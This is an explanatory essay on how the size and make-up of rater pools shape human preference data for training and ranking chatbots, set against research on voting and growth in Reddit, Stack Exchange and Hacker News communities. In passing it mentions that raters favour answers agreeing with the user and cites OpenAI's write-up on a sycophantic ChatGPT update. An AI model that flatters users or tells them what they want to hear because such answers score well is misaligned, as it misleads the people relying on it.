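# How the size and make-up of a rater pool affect human preference data

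## How does a person's vote become a training signal?

Human preference data are records of which of two or more answers a person preferred. Companies use these records to train AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, and public ranking sites use them to compare assistants. The people whose judgments enter a dataset or ranking form its rater pool. A rater may be a paid worker, a lawyer on an hourly contract, a volunteer, or someone who pressed a thumbs-up button in passing.

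Websites such as Reddit, Stack Overflow and Hacker News have run a similar process for much longer. Their members vote on each other's contributions, and the votes largely determine what other members see first. Long-standing members often complain that these sites got worse as they grew, because newcomers upvote jokes, quick reads and whatever is already popular, so fewer people see the careful contributions. Gathering preference data from more people could make assistants worse if this complaint is right and the same causes operate among people who rate chatbot answers, but neither condition is obviously true.

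### One upvote

Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, lists the answers to a question from highest score to lowest and shows each score beside its answer. Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) defines the score as upvotes minus downvotes. When a reader upvotes an answer, the site adds one to its score and sorts the answers again, so the next reader sees the new order and score.

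Other sites use the same clicks to rank items differently. Hacker News, a forum for technology news, divides a story's points by a power of the time since its submission, so an old story needs many more points to hold its place. User flags, anti-abuse software and moderators also move stories up or down. For comments, Reddit adopted a method from Miller's *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, which builds on a 1927 formula by Edwin Wilson. The method ranks each comment by a lower bound, which is the lowest plausible value for its true share of upvotes given the votes so far. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote gets a lower bound of about 0.62 and ranks above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes, which gets about 0.54. Subtracting downvotes from upvotes would reverse that order, with scores of 9 and 20. A comment with one upvote and no downvotes has a lower bound of only 0.21, even though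 its observed share of upvotes is 100%.

The rules for casting votes also differ between sites. In 2009, Stack Overflow limited each user to 30 votes a day and deducted reputation points from users who downvoted, while Reddit had no penalty for downvoting. A score of 20 therefore meant something different on the two sites, even if the same people voted on both.

### One comparison of two answers

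For chatbots, someone writes a prompt and the screen shows two answers. The rater picks one and, in many interfaces, also marks how much better it is. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale with a tie in the middle and an eight-point scale, from early work at Anthropic, that doesn't allow ties. The Anthropic researchers, like others, then discarded the degree of preference before training, leaving only a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected answer.

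Developers use many such records to fit a reward model, which is a language model with a small addition that lets it take a prompt and an answer and output a single number. They adjust it until the chosen answers tend to get higher numbers than the rejected ones. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring answers less likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same loop for ChatGPT, but with several reward signals used together, covering things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The weights on those signals also affect the result.

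RLHF is now only one part of training. Lambert lists it alongside instruction fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is right, as with a math problem. Raters' preferences mostly govern style and other qualities that are hard to check with a program, which are also the qualities raters are most likely to disagree about.

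### From wins to strengths

The usual bridge from choices to numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that gives each item a strength *s* and predicts how often one item will beat another:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sA − sB)))

Suppose A wins 75 of 100 comparisons with B. Setting the left side to 0.75 gives exp(−(sA − sB)) = 1/3, so the gap in strength is ln 3, or about 1.1. A gap of zero would mean an even split. Only the gap matters, since adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. Gaps also add up. If B beats C by the same 75 to 25, the gap between A and C is about 2.2, and the formula predicts that A will beat C 90 times in 100, even if no rater compared the two.

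A fitting program adjusts the gap to minimize the average penalty across comparisons. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. With a 75 to 25 split, the program settles on a gap of 1.1, where the average penalty is 0.56. The average is 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.80 at a gap of 3, where the model gives A such a high probability that each of the 25 votes against it adds a large penalty.

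A public ranking assigns a single strength to each competing system. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe this approach in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, a paper about a site where visitors vote between two anonymous models' answers. A reward model instead computes the strength from the text of the answer, so it can score answers that no person has rated. Habits in the ratings also carry over to new questions. For example, if raters tended to choose the longer answer, the reward model will tend to score long answers highly.

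The formula is an assumption about how people choose, and it can be wrong. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) uses "correctly specified" only for cases where a population's choices follow the formula. Some choices go in circles, with A over B, B over C and C over A, because a different feature decides each comparison, and no set of strengths can reproduce that pattern.

Very different rater pools can produce the same Bradley-Terry gap. Answer A could win 75 of 100 votes because every rater finds the choice hard and picks A three times in four, because 75 raters firmly prefer A and 25 firmly prefer B, or because half the pool prefers A and the other half flips coins. The gap is 1.1 in all three cases. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that no finite number of pairwise choices is enough to identify how preferences are distributed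 among raters who differ. Identifying that distribution requires rankings of three or more answers.

### Who supplies the judgments

According to Lambert, paid workers produce the datasets behind the most popular assistants. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs the company gives to workers from outside data platforms. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported that OpenAI has thousands of contractors improving its models. As the title says, some were fired for using AI to do this work, so a label attributed to a person may not reflect human judgment.

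*他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the work of a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing job to automation. The data company Mercor hired her to join several hundred people writing sample questions, ideal answers and detailed lists of what made an answer ideal. The project paused two days after she started, and the client then cancelled it. Her next job was to score real users' conversations with a chatbot for tone and for how well the chatbot followed instructions. She started on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after signing, and worked until she had to sleep.

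Domain experts are a growing part of this workforce. Recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and Mercor told reporters that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on simple ratings became good at sounding clever without becoming reliable enough to use, so AI companies began paying professionals to write down what good work in their field looks like.

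Volunteers supply data through public arenas. *compar:IA* (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026) describes one run by the French government. A visitor types any prompt and reads two unlabelled answers. They can continue the conversation before voting, and they learn which models wrote the answers only after they vote. The site has no accounts, payments or badges. By February 2026 it had collected more than 250,000 votes, and it fits a Bradley-Terry ranking to them.

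Ordinary users contribute too, often without thinking of themselves as raters. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks the user to choose one, and it offers thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In April 2025 OpenAI added the thumbs data to the reward signals for one update. Hired staff may also read users' conversations, as *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) found at OpenAI.

Cost pushes developers to replace some human raters with AI judges. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a single human preference costs a dollar or more, while an AI judgment costs less than a cent. He says AI feedback has not fully replaced human data, which companies still treat as a competitive advantage.

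### What growth changes

Forum members who blame growth may mean several changes that happen together, including a rise in the number of raters and a shift in the pool's composition, which is its mix of skills, motives, effort and values. Composition can change quickly. Termignon and colleagues report that PIX, a national platform for digital skills, has built compar:IA into its AI course, and they expect more than 1.5 million students to use the arena that way in 2026. The site had about 300,000 visitors in its first sixteen months. If many of those students vote, the typical voter will be someone doing coursework.

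Growing the rater pool can also change the judging conditions, meaning how much time a rater has for each item, whether earlier scores are visible, and what the rater gains or loses by giving a particular verdict. Under different conditions from those of her Sunday night, such as a morning when she was rested, Katya might have judged the same conversations differently, even with the same skills and values.

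On a website, these things tend to change together. More members bring more posts, less attention for each post, and higher vote counts on the popular ones. Comparing the site before and after a growth spurt therefore cannot isolate the cause. A company that buys ratings has more control. It can double the number of raters while keeping the instructions and pay the same, or keep the number fixed and replace general workers with specialists. This makes preference data better than the forums themselves for testing the forum members' complaint, at least where companies publish what they find.

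### What can go wrong with the votes

Random noise consists of errors that fall in either direction, such as those caused by misclicks, fatigue or guessing. In the earlier case where A wins 75 of 100 votes, if one vote in five becomes a coin flip, A wins about 70 and the gap shrinks from 1.1 to 0.85. A still ranks first, but it takes more votes to see this clearly.

Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeler who rewards confidence even when the answer is wrong. Suppose B is the worse answer, but its confident tone adds 1.5 to its strength for a typical rater. The gap falls from 1.1 to −0.4, and A wins only about 40 times in 100. Adding raters with the same bias makes the estimate of this wrong win rate more precise.

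The third kind of damage is a shift in what the votes measure. The raters make no mistake by their own standards, but they are answering a different question. If a forum's members once upvoted posts that taught them something and now upvote posts that amuse them, the scores may still be an accurate measure of amusement. Termignon and colleagues warn that their chatbot ranking reflects what users prefer, which is not the same as how well a model performs a task. Reading the ranking as a test of ability therefore misinterprets the votes.

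Whether something counts as a bias or a shift depends on what the collector wanted to know. A preference for long answers is a bias if the collector wanted to measure correctness, but a result if the collector wanted to know what people enjoy reading. Written instructions should settle this for hired raters, but Lambert lists it as an open question whether they follow the instructions or their own values.

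He also offers a rule of thumb that human preference data are "high-noise and low-bias" while AI judgments are the reverse. This is best taken as a comparison between the two sources, since he warns in the same book that human raters favour wordy answers, particular formatting and agreement with the user, and that an answer's opening can sway them too much.

### How far the two settings match

| Rater | Who chooses the item | Are earlier votes visible? | What the rater receives |
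|---|---|---|---|
| Member of a voting community | The member | Usually | Nothing, or standing on the site |
| Hired rater | The platform or client | Usually not | Pay |
| compar:IA volunteer | The volunteer writes the prompt; the site supplies the answers | No | Free use of the models |
| User pressing thumbs-up | The user | No | Nothing directly |

The analogy is weakest in the third column. On a forum, an early lead can attract more votes because people see it and because the ranking then shows the leading post to more people. A hired rater who sees two answers and no tally cannot be influenced by earlier votes in this way, so an argument from popular posts to chatbot ratings cannot rely on this effect.

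Hired raters share a set of instructions, and reviewers check their work. Lambert describes contracts in which the buyer uses the first weekly batches to calibrate the work and throws out much of the early data. Shared instructions, calibration and review can reduce noise, but they can also teach all the raters the same mistake. Contractors who secretly use a chatbot to do the task create a similar problem, since many apparently separate judgments may then come from one model.

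Forums have an advantage in letting members choose which posts to vote on. A member who knows nothing about a topic can scroll past a post without affecting its score. A hired rater who knows just as little still has to give a verdict, and the guess is recorded in the same way as an informed verdict. The hired rater also has to pick a winner when both answers are bad, unless the form allows a tie, whereas forum members can leave two bad posts at zero.

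Bias in a reward model's score can also affect far more people than bias in a forum's score. A forum's score sorts posts that people have already written, so a misplaced post affects only the readers of one page. Training adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores higher, so the same bias can turn up in answers to millions of people who never rated anything.

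## Do voting communities get worse as they grow?

Complaints that online communities get worse as they grow are older than voting sites. In the 1980s most people on Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups, were computer professionals and hobbyists. Each September a new class of university students got access and annoyed the regulars by ignoring their customs, which the students eventually learned or left. Commercial providers began offering the public access in late 1993, and from then on newcomers arrived all year round. In January 1994 a user named David Fischer wrote that September 1993 would go down in history as "the September that never ended". People still call a flood of newcomers an Eternal September. Kiene, Monroy-Hernández and Hill found in *Surviving an "Eternal September"* (2016) that Reddit's horror-story forum r/NoSleep took in such a flood without major disruption.

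Members who say that a site got worse may mean that they like the posts less, that the subject has drifted, that contributions have become shallower, or that a few popular posts get all the attention. Any of these can happen without the others, so a study that rules out one may provide no evidence about the rest.

### Ten forums that became defaults

A forum may grow because its content has already become more broadly appealing, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of growth itself. *Better When It Was Smaller?* (Lin, Salehi and colleagues, 2017) avoided this problem by studying ten Reddit forums that the site's administrators added to a list of "defaults". Reddit has thousands of forums, called subreddits, but only a few were defaults. Every new account joined these automatically, and visitors saw them without logging in. Four of the ten subreddits became defaults in July 2013 and the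 other six in May 2014. One of them, NotTheOnion, had 239,805 subscribers just before it was added and more than 3 million a year later.

Many of those subscribers never took part, so the researchers measured size by the number of people who commented at least once in a given month. That number rose sharply in all ten subreddits, but the trend after that differed between them. Over the first year as a default, it tripled at DataIsBeautiful and fell by about 9% at Books.

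The researchers analyzed 45.7 million comments from January 2011 to September 2016. For the main tests, they compared the twelve months before each subreddit became a default with the six months during the change and the twelve months after. In their regressions, they gave each subreddit its own baseline and marked the months with heavy moderation, which tended to have higher scores.

The average comment's score fell by 0.35 points during the change, then rose to 0.30 points above its starting level. Both shifts are small relative to the model's baseline of 4.9. To track complaints, the researchers used a text-analysis tool to expand the seed phrases "repost" and "shitty post" into a longer list, then counted the comments containing any phrase on it. At baseline, about 1.2% of comments did. That share fell by about 0.1 percentage points during the change and stayed lower afterwards.

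The researchers next tested whether the forums had become generic. They used a topic model, which groups words into themes by how often they occur together, to estimate each subreddit's mix of themes every month. They then measured how much this mix differed from that of a random sample of comments from all of Reddit. The difference barely changed in either period, and neither change was statistically significant.

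The one clear change for the worse was that attention became more concentrated on a few posts as the subreddits grew. For each month, the researchers linked any two people who had both commented on at least two of the same posts. When commenters crowd onto the same few posts, a larger share of them have many links. An exponent, α, describes how steeply the number of people drops off as the number of links rises, so a low α means crowding. Across the ten subreddits, α was roughly proportional to the number of active commenters raised to the power −0.156, which means a tenfold increase in commenters lowers α by about 30%. The researchers found the same relationship at Facepalm, a subreddit that never became a default, so crowding seems to come with size rather than with default status.

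### When the judges change too

Lin and colleagues conclude that communities remain high-quality after massive growth, but newcomers cast many of the votes behind that conclusion. Suppose a forum has 100 voters, and 30 of them upvote a certain kind of joke while 50 downvote it, for a score of −20. Then 300 newcomers arrive, and 150 of them upvote that kind of joke while 30 downvote it, which raises its score to +100. Neither the joke nor the original members' opinion of it has changed, but anyone looking only at scores would think the forum's readers had become much happier with its content.

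The researchers partly concede this. They write that they did not separate two possible reasons for the recovery: new users outvoting old ones, and the content improving. Outsiders could not easily have separated these, because Reddit's public data give only vote totals, not who voted or when. The researchers also write that long-standing members may be dissatisfied even if average satisfaction is high.

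Another problem with scores is that they grow with the number of voters, even if newcomers have exactly the same taste as everyone else. A comment that 60% of voters like and 40% dislike gets +2 from ten voters and +20 from a hundred. Scores also rose steadily at Facepalm, which had no sudden influx, and the regression has no term for such a trend. The final gain of 0.30 points may therefore have little to do with how anyone felt about the newcomers. The earlier dip is harder to dismiss, since a rising trend would have pushed scores up. But a burst of new comments with few votes each could still have caused the dip without any fall in quality.

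The complaint figures have the same weakness, because newcomers also write many of the comments in the denominator. If old members write 12 complaints in every 1,000 comments, and newcomers add another 1,000 comments with 8 complaints, the rate falls from 1.2% to 1.0% even though no old member is happier. Lin and colleagues suggest that unhappy old members may have stopped commenting and expressed their displeasure through votes instead, which would be consistent with scores dipping while complaints fell.

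The topic result doesn't depend on anyone's approval, but it answers a narrower question, because a forum about books can keep discussing books in much the same vocabulary while the discussion gets shallower. These doubts apply least to the crowding finding, which the researchers derived from where people commented, not what they liked. The study covered default forums, which Reddit's staff picked, probably favouring broad subjects, and the researchers warn that small or niche communities might react differently.

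A company that trains assistants would face the same ambiguity if it replaced its raters between two versions of a model and saw approval go up. Unlike the forum researchers, it could have the new raters judge answers that the previous raters had already judged, and see how much of the rise comes from the change of raters.

### Stock tips before and after GameStop

One solution is to measure quality by something that members' votes cannot alter. On r/wallstreetbets, a subreddit for speculative trading, members post research reports recommending stocks, and anyone can check later how the stocks did. In January 2021, many members bought shares in the video-game retailer GameStop, which hedge funds had bet against. Amid the news coverage, membership grew from 1.7 million to around 8.5 million that month, according to *Democratization of Retail Trading* (2023).

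Bradley, Hanousek and colleagues (2023), in *Place Your Bets?*, compared reports from before and after the surge. The earlier recommendations significantly predicted both stock returns and news about companies' cash flow, but the later ones predicted neither. According to Such Science's summary, *New study finds Wallstreetbets tips have declined in predictive value since 2021*, the sample was 5,050 reports from July 2018 to June 2021, and those from before the surge forecast returns especially well when commenters agreed with them. The crowd's reaction had therefore contained real information, but this advantage disappeared after the surge.

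This is the best evidence here that quality actually fell after a community grew, but it is less clear that growth itself was responsible. A larger readership might have eliminated the returns by acting on good reports faster, though that would not readily explain why the reports also stopped predicting cash-flow news. The more serious rival explanation is that what people wanted from the forum changed. After the surge, a much larger fraction of reports dealt with attention-grabbing stocks or with the prospect of pushing a price up by buying together, and the loss of accuracy was concentrated in those reports. *Democratization of Retail Trading* describes the GameStop episode as a movement that appealed to people who wanted to punish hedge funds as well as make large gains. People who join for such reasons may upvote a report because it rallies them, whether or not its forecast is sound.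 The evidence also comes from only one subreddit, and the "after" period covers only about six months of a very unusual market. A five- or tenfold expansion that brought in people with the same aims as the existing members might have gone differently.

### More pictures, fewer blogs

*Evolution of Reddit* (Singer, Flöck and colleagues, 2014) looked at a slower change across the whole of Reddit. It analysed about 59 million submissions from 2008 to 2012, each either a link to another site or a text post on Reddit itself. The number of submissions grew exponentially over that period, and there was a large shift in where the links led.

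| Site linked to | Share of submissions, mid-2008 | Mid-2010 | End of 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imgur (images) | 0% | 7.3% | 26.6% |
| YouTube (videos) | 2.4% | 6.2% | 8.7% |
| Quickmeme (captioned joke images) | 0% | 0% | 3.1% |
| Blogspot (blogs) | 7.7% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| WordPress (blogs) | 1.4% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

Votes shifted toward images more than submissions did. The researchers sorted the 100 most common sources, which accounted for 69% of submissions, by type. Images received about 16% of votes at the start of 2008 and about 85% at the end of 2012. By then, submissions were split roughly equally between text and media. Members who remembered a front page full of articles and now saw mostly pictures had noticed a real change.

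Nobody in the study graded the submissions, so we can't tell from it whether this was a decline, though many Reddit users thought it was. A Blogspot link could lead to spam and an Imgur link to an original photograph. Imgur's figures also overstate the growth of images, because its founder built it for Reddit users and it took traffic from older image hosts. Some of what people once posted on blogs probably moved into text posts on Reddit, although the researchers doubt that all of it did. Because total submissions were growing exponentially, the number of links to a type of site could also rise while its share fell. The number of different websites that members linked to in a month tripled, from 34,082 to 103,660.

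Meanwhile, submissions spread across many more subreddits. In early 2008, 213 subreddits received submissions in a month, compared with 32,202 at the end of 2012. The 20 largest received about 80% of submissions in mid-2008 and less than 40% at the end of 2012. Part of this change was reorganization, since Reddit closed its general-purpose forum in 2011 and its topics moved to other subreddits. Still, a reader who wanted articles on one subject could choose subreddits devoted to it and see far fewer of the pictures that dominated the site-wide totals.

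Comments followed a different trend from votes. Text posts on Reddit itself drew about 4% of comments at the start and 50% at the end, but only about 8% of votes. Reddit had therefore become a picture site if judged by votes, but a discussion board if judged by comments. Singer and colleagues decline to call the change good or bad, which seems right given their evidence. They also found that the average submission's score rose over the period, which they took to mean that users had become less critical. But this average, like the scores in the later study of defaults, comes from a changing set of voters.

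### Shorter comments from newer members

If growth brings in people who put in less effort, sorting members by when they joined should show it. Barbosa, Cosley and colleagues (2015) did this in *Averaging Gone Wrong*, using 1.17 billion Reddit comments from 2007 to 2014. The average comment got a fifth shorter over those years, which could easily be read as people gradually putting in less effort.

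Nearly every group was writing longer comments than in its first year. In 2014, people who had joined in 2008 wrote comments about 16% longer than in the year they joined. The increase was about 11% for those who had joined in 2010 and 3% for those who had joined in 2012. The overall average fell because each new group started with shorter comments and there were so many more new people. Statisticians call a reversal like this Simpson's paradox. For example, if a forum's members write 100 comments averaging 200 words, then later write 100 averaging 220 words while newcomers write 300 averaging 160, the average drops from 200 to 175 although the original members are writing longer comments.

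The site-wide change was real, but it came from a change in the mix of members, not from existing members becoming lazier. Trying to win back the old members' effort because of the average would not have addressed the cause. Averages can mislead in preference data too. If the average time raters spend on a comparison falls after a hiring round, the veterans may be working just as carefully as before.

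Among users who stayed, later arrivals also posted less often than earlier ones and showed no sign of catching up. Within each year's group, people who wrote longer comments tended to leave sooner. This fits the old complaint that careful contributors drift away, though Barbosa and colleagues call the pattern surprising and cannot tell why it occurs. Length is also only a rough measure of effort, and a less reliable one of quality. Reddit users have suggested that the site's points system rewards several short comments over one long one, which would shorten comments even if members had as much to say. The overall decline had also stopped by 2014, when the average was slightly above that of 2013.

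Ferrara, Alipourfard and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamics of Content Quality in Collaborative Knowledge Production*, used a somewhat better proxy. They studied Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow, where the person who asked a question can accept one answer as the most helpful. Askers accepted about 25% of the tenth of answers that came from the newest members, and 40% of the tenth that came from the longest-standing members. The gap may arise partly because members improve with practice and partly because people who write poor answers leave. Either way, a sudden intake of new members would raise the proportion of weaker answers, at least until the newcomers learned or left. The figures cannot show whether answers got worse overall, because askers accept at most one answer per question, so acceptance rates could stay the same even if every answer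 got worse.

### Bigger sites, and the people who vote

A site can also grow while most of its rater pools stay about the same size. In the archive used in *Bottom-up systems at scale* (2024), the number of active subreddits rose from 3,599 in 2011 to 62,053 in 2020, but the typical subreddit did not get systematically larger. New users mostly spread across new forums. Anyone who attributes changes in one forum to Reddit's overall growth needs to check that the forum itself grew.

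New members also tend to take part less. Veselovsky and Anderson (2023), in *Reddit in the Time of COVID*, examined the surge at the start of the pandemic, when the number of new accounts was about 52% higher than in the previous year. People who joined then were less active on average than earlier groups and less likely to stay. Across Reddit, users who wrote more than 50 comments in a month eventually wrote nearly 73% of all comments, the highest share on record. *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities* (2025) reports that the gap between light and heavy commenters widens as subreddits get larger, and by more than it would if users were assigned to subreddits at random.

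Voting may be spread across more users than commenting, because it takes less effort. In a survey of Reddit users by Singer and colleagues, 55% of respondents said they voted often or very often, and 32% said the same of commenting. The respondents were volunteers from two subreddits, one of them for people interested in how Reddit works, so they were probably not typical users. Even so, studies of commenters may not describe the people whose votes set the ranking.

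Hacker News grew quickly with little apparent change in its rankings. In *What I've Learned from Hacker News* (2009), its creator, Paul Graham, reported that weekday traffic had grown from about 1,600 daily visitors to about 22,000 in two years, and that the front page still showed roughly the stories it would have shown at the start. He was less sure about the comments, writing that the quality of the median comment "may have decreased somewhat". Users had worried about dilution since the site was a few months old, but he thought those alarms had so far been false.

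This is one man's impression of a site he ran, and he had a stake in its success. His admission about the comments makes it somewhat more credible. He and his editors also removed certain kinds of story, so votes alone did not maintain the front page's quality. One of his guesses about why the quality lasted is that only the more thoughtful users cared enough to submit and upvote links. If so, the audience grew 14-fold while the pool of voters changed much less, and we can learn little from the site's record about what happens when the voters themselves change.

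### Sudden floods, studied more recently

Research since 2022 has mostly looked at sudden bursts of attention. *Understanding Community Resilience* (Chan, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) followed 6,306 posts that reached Reddit's front page from 1,320 subreddits. On average, these posts attracted 70 times as many newcomers as other posts in the same subreddits, 45 times as many comments and 42 times as many comments that were later removed. This is a lot of extra work for volunteer moderators, but removals rose about as much as comments did, so the figures give no sign that a larger fraction of comments broke the rules. The effect on the rest of the subreddit lasted about 12 hours. Such bursts affect smaller subreddits more, according to work reviewed in *Community Archetypes* (2023), which argues that size is too blunt a measure of how members experience a community.

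In at least some communities, votes shift towards established members when many newcomers arrive, which is the opposite of what the complaint would predict. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Effects of Event-induced Sudden Influx of Newcomers*, studied fan communities for pop musicians, where events bring in many new people at once. The newcomers expressed more hate speech and negative sentiment than existing members. During the events, existing members' contributions tended to receive more upvotes than before or after, while the newcomers' tended to receive fewer.

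*Nobody Wants to Work Anymore* (Medlar, Liu and Głowacka, 2022) examines complaints that rapid growth had changed r/antiwork, a subreddit about labour rights and whether people should have to work at all. In October 2021, after news coverage, it gained over 330,000 subscribers in two weeks, an increase of 57%. Long-standing members complained that discussion of how society could function without unnecessary labour had given way to screenshots, some of them fake, of people quitting by text message. The researchers ran a topic model on over 11 million comments and found no major shift in subject after the influx, apart from seasonal topics and items in the news.

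This apparent refutation is incomplete because the test missed much of what members were complaining about. Because so many posts were images, the researchers analysed only the comments, and only on posts with at least 50 of them. A fake resignation text and a serious essay on labour could both start a conversation about bad bosses, and the topic model would find little difference between them. The members may have been right about the posts even if the comments stayed the same.

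### Which claims of decline hold up

One multi-forum study provides good evidence that attention concentrates on a smaller share of posts as a forum grows, and this finding doesn't depend on whose taste is right. There is also good evidence that the posts voted to the top of Reddit shifted heavily towards images between 2008 and 2012. Newer members wrote shorter comments on Reddit, and on Stack Exchange their answers were accepted less often. In one forum, r/wallstreetbets, contributions became measurably less accurate after a large influx of newcomers.

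The broader belief that growth makes posts worse, or that large communities inevitably decay, rests mostly on members' impressions. The studies that seem to contradict it are weaker evidence than they appear, because scores would look the same whether the forum had improved or a new majority simply liked its posts. None of these studies increased the number of voters while keeping the mix of people the same, so they can't show whether size alone makes posts worse. The most direct test would be to have one fixed panel of readers grade posts from before and after a growth spurt without seeing the dates or scores, but none of the studies did this.

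## Why do jokes, quick reads and already popular posts gather votes?

Light posts can win more votes than careful ones even if most readers don't like them better. One possible reason is that light posts take less time to judge. A reader can vote on a joke within seconds, but has to read an essay before having an opinion of it. Another possible reason is herding, where the votes a post already has bring it more votes. Either effect could distort a site's rankings as the site grows, but the two depend on different conditions, and a company that collects preference data can remove one more easily than the other.

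### Posts that take no effort to judge

In his 2009 essay about Hacker News, Graham argued that on a news site ranked by its users' votes, "the links that are easiest to judge will take over" unless someone takes specific measures to prevent it. He called this the Fluff Principle. In his examples, a reader has to do some work to judge the proof of a new theorem and less to judge an amusing cartoon. A rant with a rallying cry for a title takes no work, because people upvote it without reading it. Since the principle is about effort, it covers political slogans as well as jokes, though a joke that only a specialist can follow is a less clear case.

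Stack Overflow's *The Trouble With Popularity* made a similar complaint in 2012 about the Stack Exchange network. One question about cartoons had drawn more than a million views, and according to the post, fun questions like it became so popular that they began to drown out everything else. It also quotes a member of a video-game subreddit, who wrote that captioned joke images collect upvotes faster than discussions because they are quick to digest. Speed can matter even if the vote totals end up equal, because sites such as Hacker News discount a story's points as it ages.

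This testimony comes from staff who were defending a policy of deleting popular questions. Their figure is for views, not votes. It also doesn't show that any other question lost readers, since many of the million views may have come from people who would otherwise not have visited the site.

### What extra viewers do to the vote

Suppose 1,000 people see both a meme and an essay. One in five upvotes the meme at a glance, which gives it 200 votes. One in ten finishes the essay, and half of those readers upvote it, which gives it 50 votes. The table shows how three kinds of change would affect these invented figures.

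| Who sees the two posts | Meme | Essay | Ratio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 regulars | 200 | 50 | 4:1 | 150 |
| 10,000 people with the regulars' habits | 2,000 | 500 | 4:1 | 1,500 |
| 1,000 regulars and 9,000 casual viewers, of whom 2% finish the essay | 2,000 | 140 | about 14:1 | 1,860 |
| 1,000 regulars who are busier, so that 2% finish the essay | 200 | 10 | 20:1 | 190 |

In the second row, the site has grown tenfold and the gap in votes is ten times as wide. That could easily convince a long-standing member that the memes are taking over, but the ratio of votes is the same as before, because adding voters isn't enough to change it.

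The casual viewers in the third row do change it, even though they differ from the regulars only in how often they finish the essay. Half of those who finish still upvote it, as among the regulars. In the last row there are no new viewers, but the regulars have less time for each post, perhaps because the site now has many more posts, and the essay does worse than in any other row. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell whether new viewers or busier regulars caused the change.

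The example also shows that a score is a poor measure of how much people liked something. Half of the people who finished the essay approved of it, compared with a fifth of those who saw the meme. This difference doesn't prove that the essay was better liked, because the people who finish an essay are mostly those who expected to enjoy it.

### Voting without reading

The effort argument assumes that many people put little work into voting. Reddit's public data can't confirm this because they don't show what voters looked at. Glenski, Pennycuff and Weninger (2017), in *Consumers and Curators*, recruited 309 Reddit users who agreed to install a browser extension that logged their clicks, page loads and votes on the site for a year. These users voted on 41,540 posts, and in 73% of cases they had opened neither the content nor the comments first.

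Of the participants who voted, 31% looked at the content or comments before voting less than a fifth of the time, while 17% did so at least four-fifths of the time. Frequent voters were no more likely to skip the content than infrequent ones, so a few very active voters don't explain the result.

Some of these votes were probably better informed than they appear in the logs. The extension recorded only what people did on Reddit while signed in, so it would not have shown that someone had already read the article on a newspaper's own site. Some posts also contain little beyond the title. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers drew conclusions only about how people voted, not about what they voted for.

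That last restriction matters for Graham's principle. The study shows that many votes take little effort, but it doesn't show that those votes go to light posts. A long investigation with a good headline can collect them too. Suppose that another 5% of the 10,000 viewers in the table's third row upvote the essay for its title alone. The essay then has 640 votes, and the ratio falls from 14:1 to about 3:1. Voting without reading has helped the essay, although most of its votes are now for the title.

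### Position and length on Stack Exchange

Voters on a question-and-answer site choose among several answers to the same question, which is closer to what chatbot raters do than choosing between a meme and an essay. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analyzed about 23 million votes cast on 250 Stack Exchange sites between 2009 and 2014. They recorded what each answer looked like just before a vote and fitted a model to predict which answer would get the vote.

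The two strongest predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of the total words in all the answers. A 300-word answer has a 75% share if the only other answer has 100 words, but a 30% share if the other has 700. Absolute length had a slightly negative effect, so answers seemed to benefit from taking up more of the screen than the others. The number of links, the readability of the text and the reputation of the person answering made little difference. Position and word share are surface cues, features that voters can notice at a glance and use instead of checking the content.

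Both cues became more important as the number of answers rose from 2 to 20, and votes became easier to predict. Burghardt and colleagues offer two explanations. Voters may be overloaded and read less of each answer when there are more of them. Or the voters who arrive late, when a question already has many answers, may be "lazier" than those who came early. The data can't separate overload, which is a change in judging conditions, from this change in the pool's composition. The researchers also considered whether later answers were simply better, but thought this unlikely because the order in which people wrote the answers had little effect on votes.

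Voters may borrow other people's judgments. They were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, although accepting an answer doesn't change its text. Askers relied on position and word share even more than voters did. Voters need a reputation of more than 15 points, which they usually earn by posting things that others upvote, so they may have relied on these cues less because they had more experience.

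The weak point of the analysis is that an answer's position also reflects its quality. The site lists answers by score, so good answers tend to be at the top, and a voter who carefully read all of them would often vote for the top one too. Long answers may also be more thorough than short ones. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate cues from quality, and call for a laboratory study that controls for quality. Their results fit the idea that people rely more on shortcuts when a page is crowded, but don't prove it.

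### Do jokes win votes because they are jokes?

Graham called the "dumb joke" the most dangerous kind of stupid comment, because people reply to it with more dumb jokes. Nobody appears to have fully tested the complaint that jokes displace substance. Researchers would have to identify the jokes, compare their scores with those of serious contributions, and check whether the serious ones lost readers as a result. Most sites don't record why a member upvoted something, although Slashdot, an older technology site, has a separate "Funny" label.

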